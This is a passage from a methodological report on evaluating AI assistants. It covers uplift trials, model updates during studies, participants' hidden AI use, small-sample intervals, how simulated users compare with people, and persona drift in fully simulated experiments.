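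Participants in an uplift study know whether they have AI, and their expectations can affect how hard they work. Researchers can at least hide from the graders which group produced each answer. When comparing A and B, they can also hide from participants which assistant they are using, because both can appear in the same window without a name.

To deal with changing models, the interviewees wanted providers to keep a version fixed and available for the whole study. Facchini found no such guarantee in the contracts of six companies, so researchers usually have to design the trial assuming that the model may be updated.

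### An update halfway through

If people succeed 60% of the time with both A and B, and an update halfway through the study adds 10 percentage points to one or both, the result depends on the schedule.

| The update improves | A in the first half, B in the second | Both every day, in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Both assistants | B leads by 10 points | No difference |
| Only A | No difference | A leads by 5 points |
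| Only B | B leads by 10 points | B leads by 5 points |

When conditions A and B run one after the other, an update to both looks like an advantage for B. A single update could easily affect both if they are two interfaces to the same model. Anything else that changes with time, including the participants' growing skill, has the same effect. The other two results in that column are correct for one pair of versions (old A with old B, or old A with new B), but researchers who don't know about the update can't tell which pair they compared.

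Randomizing within each day cancels any change that affects both assistants equally, but not an update to only one of them. The 5-point lead is an average of no difference before the update and a 10-point lead after it. Because each day includes both assistants, researchers who know the date of the update can analyse the two periods separately.

That analysis has little power in a small study. If ten participants finish before the update and ten after it, the estimated change in the difference has a standard error of about 13 points, so the analysis would usually miss a 10-point change. The anchor prompts described earlier, with 500 answers in each batch, could easily detect a change of that size. But they show only that the assistant answers fixed prompts differently, and people may do equally well with the new version.

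A model update is harder to handle when it is released gradually, because participants can get different versions on the same day. Paskov and colleagues regard this as a threat to the causal comparison, whereas an update that reaches everyone at once mainly changes what the study measures. Researchers can store the model name and any configuration code with every reply to help separate the versions, if the provider reports them accurately.

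### METR's trials with software developers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects. It randomly assigned each developer to do some tasks with AI tools and others without. Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, according to a summary by Domenic, a participant who worked on jsdom. The 95% interval ran from about 2% to 40% longer.

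Comparing each developer with and without AI was a strong design for so few people, but the interval barely excludes zero. Its width implies a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the trial had 80% power only for effects of about 27% or more. If readers heard of the trial because its result was surprising and significant, 19% probably overestimates the slowdown. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, as Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research*, so researchers can't replace the measurement with a questionnaire.

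METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026, it considered the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI (METR, 2026). Many more developers than before had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR expects this to bias the estimated speed-up downwards.

Developers who refuse to work without AI can bias a trial's estimate of the time it saves. Suppose that AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and saves the other half nothing, for an average of 20%. If half of the first group refuse to work without it, that group makes up only a third of the remaining participants, and the average falls to 13%. Recruiting more people in the same way would not correct this. Developers who choose their own tasks could cause a similar bias by withholding the tasks for which they most want AI.

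Some posts presented the follow-up as evidence of an 18% productivity gain, which Bowley considers a misreading. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

A trial that compares two assistants avoids this problem, since nobody has to give up AI, but it can't measure the total benefit of having AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using gradual product launches instead. If a company can't give a new tool to everyone at once, it can choose at random who gets it first. Those still waiting form the control group, and they have less reason to refuse because they lose nothing they already have.

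### Participants who use AI without saying so

Some participants agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more of this cheating than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Paying participants for good results makes them try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Hidden AI use in the control group makes the benefit of AI look smaller. If AI adds 20 points and 30% of the control group use it and benefit equally, the measured difference is only 14 points. Detecting 14 points takes about twice as many participants as detecting 20. Researchers who know the rate of hidden use can correct for it by dividing the measured difference by the gap in AI use between the groups, here 14/0.7 = 20. But if only 20% admit to using AI, the corrected figure is 17.5. Removing the people who admit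 it is riskier, because they may be the ones who found the tasks hardest, and the control group would then look more able than it was.

The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty after the study, letting participants admit to using AI without losing their pay. Restricted laptops and blocked websites are practical mainly in a laboratory, and even there participants can still use their phones. An amnesty can work remotely but depends on participants being honest.

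Software that tries to recognize AI-written text also flags some human answers, and these false flags can outnumber the correct ones when few participants use AI. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI answers and flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 20 of 200 answers, the detector would flag 16 AI answers and 9 human ones, so more than a third of the flags would be false. If AI wrote only 2, about ten of the eleven or twelve flags would be false. Such a detector could help estimate how common AI text is if its error rates are known for the models people currently use, but a flag is weak evidence against any one participant. The detector also can't identify someone who gets an idea from AI and writes the answer in their own words.

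In the invented study everyone uses an assistant, but a remote participant might also secretly let a different model write their messages to A and B. The log would then contain conversations between two language models, labelled as conversations with a human. If the researchers used those conversations to check their simulated user, that user would seem more realistic than it is. Recording pasted text and typing times can reveal some of these cases, although people also paste notes they wrote themselves.

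### Intervals for small samples

Even when participants are honest and the assistant doesn't change, common statistical methods can understate uncertainty in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested many methods on simulated and real evaluation data with 15 to 100 items. The paper's software, evalstats, chooses a method automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

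Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap for samples below 100. This popular method draws new samples from the observed data and measures how much the result varies between them. A small sample may miss rare outcomes, in which case the new samples can't contain them either. Nearly all the bootstrap intervals in the simulations were too narrow. For pass-fail scores from paired conditions, none reached the intended 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

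For that kind of data, the software uses an interval by Bonett and Price. Suppose that twenty people each try one task with A and a matched one with B. Eight succeed only with B, two succeed only with A, and the other ten have the same result with both. The observed difference is (8 − 2)/20, or 30 points, and the ordinary interval runs from 2 to 58. Bonett and Price add one person to each of the two unequal groups, which gives 9, 3 and a total of 22:

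- The adjusted difference is (9 − 3)/22 = 0.273.
- The standard error is √[(9/22 + 3/22 − 0.273²)/22] = 0.146.
- The 95% interval is 0.273 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or from −1 to 56 points.

The ordinary interval excludes zero, but the adjusted one includes it. McNemar's mid-p, the p-value that evalstats uses for such data, is 0.065 here, which is consistent with the adjusted interval.

For other paired data, the software uses intervals suited to bounded scores or rating scales. Arawjo has not yet validated the software's intervals for separate groups, so most uplift studies cannot use them. Users must decide what counts as an item. If the researchers entered all 120 differences from the invented study, the software would treat them as independent, although they come from only twenty people. Averaging each person's six differences first avoids this, though it treats the tasks as fixed.

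Arawjo also warns against running statistical tests directly on a language model's grades, even if the model agrees well with human graders. In simulations with rating scales, false positives were most common at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent grader adds little noise, so even a slight preference for one assistant's style can produce a statistically significant result.

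Prediction-powered inference corrects for such a preference by using a random sample of human grades. Suppose the model scores B's plans 8 points higher than A's over all 120 pairs. On 20 randomly chosen pairs that people also graded, the model's gap in favour of B is 6 points larger than theirs. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the 6 points and leaves a difference of 2. If the model's grades explain 40% of the variance in the human grades, this estimate is about as precise as one from 30 pairs graded only by people. Arawjo considers a model too poor to use if its grades explain less than 20%.

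### What small qualitative studies are for

Many researchers in human-computer interaction would object that power and intervals are the wrong standards for their work. Caine classified 44% of the CHI studies as qualitative, meaning they had no statistical analysis. Such studies might examine how people decide whether to trust an assistant, or where they get stuck. Researchers often stop recruiting for them when new interviews bring up no new themes. Caine also objects to reviewers who dismiss a sample as "too small" without saying what it is too small for, since a study's value rises gradually with each participant.

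A small sample can be enough to show that something happens. If 30% of users run into a particular problem, a group of twelve participants has a 99% chance of including at least one who does. For a problem that affects 5% of users, the chance is 46%. Twelve people can reveal most of the common problems, but they can't show how common each one is or rule out rare ones.

The reasons for using small samples in qualitative research don't justify them in studies that claim one system is better than another. In Caine's data, in-person studies with statistical analysis averaged only 20 participants, compared with 14 for qualitative ones. A paper can combine qualitative and statistical evidence, but observations from twelve interviews don't increase the power of a significance test on the same twelve people.

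Paskov and colleagues' interviews are themselves a small qualitative study. Nearly all the interviewees worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company. The later interviews added few new themes, so the list of problems is probably fairly complete for researchers like these. A second team could interview other researchers, perhaps from companies, to see whether they describe the same problems. But the interviews can't show what proportion of trials have had a model change partway through.

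## Simulated users compared with people on the same tasks

Simulated users avoid most of the difficulties of human trials. They don't drop out or secretly use another AI, and researchers can run them again whenever a new assistant appears. They are also cheaper. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports costs for maths tutoring and document writing of 9 or 10 cents per simulated conversation and $5.33 to $6.50 per human one. At those prices, the example's 1,200 simulated conversations would cost about $115 and its 240 human ones about $1,400.

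To find out whether a repeatable simulated result also holds for people, researchers have to give people and simulated users the same tasks with the same assistant.

### Customer service with 451 people and 31 simulators

In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an assistant serves customers of an airline and an online shop. It must look up records, follow company policy and make the right changes in a database, which is then automatically compared with the correct final state. A language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer instead. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers. The assistant was always GPT-5.2.

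The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Chance probably raised that figure a little, since it is the highest of many, but chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 6 points between a single simulator and people. The assistant succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people themselves. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

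The conversations suggest why the assistant had an easier time with GPT-4o as the user. Of the messages people sent, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. In one task, a participant who wanted to return an air purifier gave a name and postcode only when asked, didn't know the order number, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o explained everything in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the assistant opened the wrong booking. The participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested how to carry on.

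### How the index works

Zhou and colleagues combine six scores, each from 0 to 100, into a User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6

D₁ to D₄ cover communication style, how the user gives out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several features, such as the share of polite messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H). GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or 48.

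The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the assistant's success rates with people and with the simulator, across five levels of task difficulty. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the simulator's ratings of a conversation and people's ratings.

The first column of the table compares the groups of participants with each other, which gives a realistic ceiling.

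| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the least human-like in conversation, predicted the assistant's success at each level of difficulty as well as one group of people predicted another's. A researcher who only needs success rates could reasonably prefer Claude, so the separate scores are more useful than the index. The behaviour scores compare averages over all conversations, so a simulator could match people's average politeness while playing the same moderately polite customer every time.

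More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The index tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's models. The study tested no models later than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show how later ones would do, but it gives no reason to expect the gap between simulated users and people to close by itself.

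Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator behave more like people by asking GPT-5-mini, on 50 of the tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Feature | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words sent in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
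| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Politeness and the flow of information moved towards the human figures. Uncertainty overshot them, and the simulator expressed less emotion than before despite the request for frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was a small test of one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist. To show that it works, researchers would have to test it on conversations they didn't use to write it.

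### The simulating model as a source of variance

Most studies use only one model to play the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the 115 shop tasks from τ-bench with four models as the customer and GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

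The evidence for this 8.9-point gap is weaker than its size suggests. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs with the two Claude models had standard deviations of 3.3 and 3.5 points. The difference therefore has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and it is the largest of six possible comparisons. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the benchmark in training. Still, the range across Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators is even wider. Tests against stored conversations also find large differences between simulating models. For instance, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that models differed widely in how much their objections depended on whether the assistant had challenged them.

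The choice of simulating model can therefore have its own variance component. After allowing for noise between runs, the four success rates imply a standard deviation of roughly 4 points between models. In the invented study, the 600 simulated conversations with each assistant leave a random error of about 2 points in that assistant's success rate. If one model plays every user, the total error is about 4.5 points, and adding conversations barely reduces it. Dividing the same 600 conversations among four simulating models lowers the total error to about 2.8 points. These figures are rough because four models give a poor estimate of how much models vary. They also apply only to a single assistant's success rate, since part of this error cancels in the difference between A and B.

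### Unequal accuracy across groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks, again with GPT-4o as the assistant. To choose the 18, the researchers had GPT-4o play both customer and assistant five times on each candidate task. They took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50% by design.

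| US participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulated average is almost exactly right for the first group and 11 points too high for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success between the two groups was 19 points. The overall difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But everyone in the first group was White and everyone in the second was Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

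Even for the first group, the average is correct only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Among all US participants, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Part of the first gap comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. An assistant that solves a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row, so more simulated runs would probably have produced some successes on the tasks it had always failed. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by defining difficulty from the combined results of all their simulators.

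The results for the other countries are less certain. Among people aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. Each group had only about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. Because the measure ignores the sign of each gap, chance alone would give even a perfect simulator an error of about 7 points. The assistant's success rates didn't differ significantly between countries.

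Changing the prompt improved the simulated customer's match with some groups and worsened it with others. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted the simulated customer to limit its politeness, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city improved the match for India by 7.9 points and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6. Some of these changes are probably noise because there were so few tasks and people, but the results offer little support for simulating a population by naming it in the prompt.

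Conversations with people and with simulated users also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones, and the assistant alone for 24% and 49%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much time on the assistant's mistakes and too little on helping people who misunderstand it or leave something out.

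### Medical advice: 1,298 people and one simulated patient

The mismatch was larger in a trial of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. The researchers later repeated the trial with GPT-4o as the patient, running ten conversations with each assistant for each of the ten scenarios.

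| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the assistants | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the assistants | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with an assistant were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions. Testing with simulated patients alone would not have revealed this, because they named a relevant condition nearly twice as often as people did. Two problems in the transcripts may explain the human results. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information that the assistant needed. The assistants also mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of human conversations, but participants often didn't include it in their answers. GPT-4o, which simulated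 the patients, was told in its prompt that it had no medical knowledge, but it does have such knowledge and could probably recognise the right suggestion in a list.

The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. If ten different people each had a 57% chance of choosing correctly, they would all get the same result less than 1% of the time. All the simulated patients had the same prompt, and the ten runs behaved much like one person answering ten times (P close to 1 in the variance formula). An interval based on 300 independent patients would therefore be far too narrow.

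Bean and colleagues also checked whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were easier for people. For choosing an action, a simulated score 10 points higher went with a human score only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no visible relationship. This lack of correlation is much less well established than the overestimate of people's accuracy. With only ten scenarios per assistant, the estimates are imprecise, and one of the slopes for conditions has an interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. Simulated scores of 0% and 100% also flatten the slope, even when the order of difficulty is right. The trial tested only one simulating model and one prompt, and the researchers added the simulations after registering their plan for the human study.

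### Rankings of assistants

Simulation has been better at ranking assistants than at estimating exact success rates, and many researchers need only the ranking. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the assistants. The researchers divided the conversations for each kind of task into 27 groups, by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's across these groups was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the prompt included a profile of the person, with details such as typical message length and feedback style.

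These good results may not carry over fully to a new assistant. Dou and colleagues drew each profile from the same person's conversation with the assistant under test. Someone whose profile mentions frequent complaints may have had a poor tutor, so the profile could contain some of what the simulation is supposed to predict. With 27 groups, the interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.54 to 0.89. In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to every assistant except two small models from the Phi-3 family, so much of that correlation may come from distinguishing those two weakest models from the rest. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulators trained to produce ratings agreed better with the same human ratings than prompted simulators did.

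In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four assistants about subjects they chose, then ranked them. GPT-4o, given each person's profile, then held its own conversations with the same four assistants and ranked them. The overall order was the same for people and simulated users, and the estimated strengths of the assistants correlated at 0.98, though a high correlation is easy to reach with only four points.

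Predictions for individuals were poor. The simulated user picked its human counterpart's favourite 32.3% of the time, while guessing would achieve 25%. People's own ratings matched their first choice 68.8% of the time. A weak signal can still produce the right overall order, because averaging over 1,855 comparisons removes errors that don't favour any assistant. One such error was a large bias towards the assistant listed first in the prompt, which the simulator ranked best in 44.9% of cases, compared with 7.2% for the one listed last. Kirk and colleagues had randomized the order, so this bias added noise without favouring any assistant, but with a fixed order it would have decided the result.

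Agreement on the assistants' ranking may also depend on preferences that people and simulators share. Both preferred longer conversations to a similar degree, and the two winning assistants wrote the longest replies. Agreement might be weaker if the assistants differed in something that affected people's preferences but not the simulators'. In simulated conversations, the assistants also flattered the user more and expressed firmer opinions, apparently in part because the simulated users wrote differently and raised different subjects.

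A shopping study had a similar mix of results. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus and built a simulated twin of each from a detailed survey. The twins took about as many turns as the people (2.1 and 1.9) and gave similar ratings on most questions, but they chose the same product as their human counterpart in only 1.3% of cases. That figure is hard to judge because nobody measured how often a person would choose the same product twice.

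### Role-playing participants and faulty tasks

The people in the τ-bench and medical studies were also playing a part. A participant who forgets one of three written requests fails the task, whereas a real customer usually knows what they came for, so the human success rate of 63.6% may be too low. But real customers can be angrier, or less clear about what they want, than someone with a script. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that a language model judged properly role-played. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject people who wrote in unusual ways, the remaining participants were more like the simulators than people in general are. The participants in PRISM-X had no script and gave their own preferences, so role-play can't explain the poor individual predictions there.

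Later audits found mistakes in the benchmark's tasks and in its automatic check. Of the conversations that failed the check, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither judgement is fully reliable, because the check can reject a reasonable alternative and participants can't see what the assistant did to the database. People and simulated users faced the same tasks, so faults that affect all users equally cancel out in the comparison. But a check that accepts only one outcome favours simulated users that follow the script closely, so the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% could partly measure how closely users follow instructions. The differences in message length and politeness don't depend on the check.

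### Several simulators and a human check

Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results for several simulating models, which shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of model. But averaging over models can't remove an error they share, and most of the general-purpose simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study made the assistant look better than human users did.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard tasks. Researchers should report whether the ranking of assistants and the main conclusions stay the same with people, and should report behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

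If researchers randomly choose which tasks people attempt within each level of difficulty, they can also use the human results to correct the simulated ones by prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for a language model's grades. This adds little precision if the simulator poorly predicts which tasks people find hard. If it explains only 5% of the variation between tasks, human results on 20 tasks combined with simulations of many more are about as precise as human results on 21.

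A test with few people can detect only large errors in a simulator. Suppose simulated users do 15 points better with B than with A, while the twenty people in the invented study do 5 points better with B. The human estimate has a standard error of 8.6 points, so it is compatible with the simulated result. It is also compatible with no true difference, which would mean the simulator exaggerates B's advantage by 15 points. Publishing both estimates with their intervals is more informative than calling the simulator validated.

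The check should include every assistant whose ranking matters. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each tested people with a single assistant, so their results can't show whether a simulator's error is the same for A and B. The error may well differ, for example because of user drift, a shift in the simulated user's unstated traits from one condition to another. If the researchers later add assistant C, they need some new human conversations with C before relying on its place in the ranking.

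## Experiments run entirely on simulated users: changing personas and matched seeds

Simulated users can favour one assistant over another because the person they portray may differ between the two conversations. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to two AI health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general ones. The persona prompt doesn't mention how fit the man is, so the model playing him infers this from the conversation. It may portray him as a serious athlete with the technical coach and as a less active man with the other. If he reports being happier with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the less active man may be easier to please.

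### How one persona becomes two people

In an experiment with people, the participants' traits exist before the experiment starts, and random assignment gives both assistants a similar mix. The average outcome with assistant a, for people who match the persona prompt, is

E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] · P(X = x | L)

A simulated user's unstated traits take shape only after the model has read the assistant's messages, so the average becomes

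E[Y | A = a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] · P(X = x | A = a, L)

- Y is the outcome, such as satisfaction, and E is its average. Y(a) is the outcome a person would have if the researchers assigned them to assistant a.
- A is the assistant that the user talks to.
- L is the set of traits in the prompt, here age and sex.
- X is the person's full set of traits, including the unstated ones. The sum runs over every possible combination x.
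- P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given".

The formulas differ only in the last factor. With people, the mix of traits depends on L alone, while in the simulation it also depends on A. This is because the model learned from text in which people's traits influence what they read and whom they talk to. If technical training advice mostly goes to athletes in that text, giving such advice makes the model more likely to simulate an athlete. Lin and colleagues therefore compare these simulations to observational studies, in which people choose their own coach.

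Some invented figures show how this can make two equally good coaches appear different. Athletes are harder to please than other users, but each group likes both coaches equally.

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes who are satisfied | 50% | 50% |
| Other users who are satisfied | 80% | 80% |
| Athletes among the simulated users | 70% | 20% |
| Satisfied simulated users | 59% | 74% |
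| Satisfied people, if 40% are athletes | 68% | 68% |

The general coach leads by 15 points in the simulation although neither coach is better, and running more conversations would only measure the false lead more precisely. Drift can also hide a real effect. If the technical coach's satisfaction rate were 15 points higher in both groups, both coaches would score 74% in the simulation.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, reported an early case of this problem. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 supermarket products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price, and asked 991 people the same kind of question. People bought less as the price rose, whereas simulated purchases first rose and then fell. Gui and Toubia also had the model fill in missing details. When the product's price was higher, the model gave higher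 prices for a competing product and for the customer's last purchase. The simulated customer at a high price was therefore in a different situation from the one at a low price.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) partly disputes this criticism. It points out that human participants may also fill in missing information according to the treatment, and treats the problem as one of whether results carry over to other settings. This is a reasonable answer for the prices of competing products, since a person who sees an expensive cola may assume that the whole shop is expensive. It doesn't work for traits that people already have, such as being an athlete, because a coach's use of technical terms doesn't change them.

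Researchers can also confound persona comparisons themselves by changing two things at once. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and American participants in English, so any difference between the groups could come from culture or language. Testing both identities in both languages would separate the two effects.

### Detecting drift with traits the assistant cannot change

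Lin and colleagues detect drift by asking the simulated user about something the treatment could not have changed in a real person. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. For the health coaches, a suitable question is how often the man played sport at school. Each question goes to a separate copy of the conversation, so the answer can't influence the satisfaction rating.

The total variation distance (TVD) measures how much the answers differ between conditions. If Z is the answer and the two conditions are 1 and 0, it is

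TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

| Sport at school | After the technical coach | After the general coach | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Sometimes | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Never | 15% | 30% | 15 points |

The differences add up to 50 points, so the TVD is 0.25. A quarter of the users in one condition would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match.

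As Lin and colleagues note, chance alone keeps this measure above zero in a small sample. If a persona answers yes or no with equal probability in both conditions, there is no drift, but the average TVD is about 0.10 with 30 conversations per condition and about 0.25 with five. Averaging over many personas doesn't remove this excess, because a distance can't be negative. Researchers can estimate the excess by comparing two batches of conversations with the same assistant.

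The question also has to suit the experiment. Asking the man's race would probably not reveal that he had become an athlete. But a question too close to the treatment may pick up a genuine effect. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues show some users a statement that mentions national security, then ask as a control how much priority the government should give to terrorism. The statement could change a real person's answer too, so part of the measured distance may not be drift.

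### Fixing more of the persona

Lin and colleagues reduce drift by adding traits to the persona prompt so that the model no longer has to infer them. To avoid choosing the traits arbitrarily, they take them from the simulated users' own answers:

1. Run the conversations with both assistants and ask each simulated user about a trait, such as whether he trains regularly.
2. For each persona, pool the answers from both conditions and draw one at random.
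3. Add that answer to the persona and start again, with the same extended persona for both assistants.
4. Measure the TVD again, and add more traits if it is still too large.

In the invented example, 70% of the men talking to one coach say they are athletic, compared with 20% of those talking to the other. If both conditions have the same number of conversations, the random draw makes 45% of the personas athletic. If fitness is the only trait that matters and the model stays consistent with it, 66.5% of users are satisfied with either coach, and the false lead of one coach over the other disappears.

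The team tested the method in three settings, with personas that at first stated only age and sex. In a survey, the simulated user read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In the other two settings, an assistant recommended a book or a film, with instructions to discuss it either favourably or unfavourably. After several turns, the user said how likely they were to read or watch it. Five of the six models played 100 personas with 30 trials each, and the sixth, Gemini 3 Flash, played ten with five trials each.

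Before any traits were added, the control answers differed substantially between conditions for most models. Adding traits reduced the total variation distance (TVD) during the survey experiment. The results were mixed for books and films. The TVD fell clearly for Gemma-4-31B in both settings but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects also changed during the first few rounds and then settled.

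In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status to the personas increased the TVD for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3. The TVD fell when the researchers then added religion, and fell further when they added questions about the subject itself, such as how the user saw immigration's effect on the local economy. This casts some doubt on the common practice of describing simulated users mainly by their demographics. Lin and colleagues recommend starting with general demographics and then adding traits chosen for the experiment.

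They also suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person. The evidence for this is thin. The two smallest and oldest models showed little drift in the film setting, but one of them, Gemma-3-4B, had the largest TVD in the survey. The other, GPT-OSS-20B, often refused to answer the control questions about films. Frequent refusals in both conditions make the answers look alike, which could hide drift.

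A smaller TVD doesn't show that the estimated effect is closer to the truth, because the team didn't run the same experiments with people. Fixing traits can also change the population as a whole. For Gemma-4-31B in the survey, the overall distribution of some control answers shifted from round to round, so the two conditions may have become more alike while both moved away from the intended population.

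Gui and Toubia compared their simulations with real consumers and found that too much detail made the simulations less accurate. When they fixed the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. The prompt had made them focus more on that price than most shoppers would, a bias known as focalism. In another test, the researchers gradually expanded the persona from 14 demographic variables to 30 variables, including personality and attitudes to money. The error in predicted purchases first fell and then rose.

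Their alternative is to tell the model about the experiment. The new prompt said that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer didn't know this. Errors fell by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. Training the model on human answers to similar questions reduced the error to 13 points with the old prompt and 11 with the new one. The new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's behaviour, whereas the old one told it to be the customer, so the change of role may explain part of the gain. The method is harder to apply to conversations, because the model would be told about the experiment but would have to simulate a user who is unaware of it.

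### Matched seeds and common random numbers

Researchers who have dealt with drift still face random error, and they can reduce it by giving both assistants the same luck. In simulation theory, this technique is called common random numbers. If A and B are the scores of the two assistants, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

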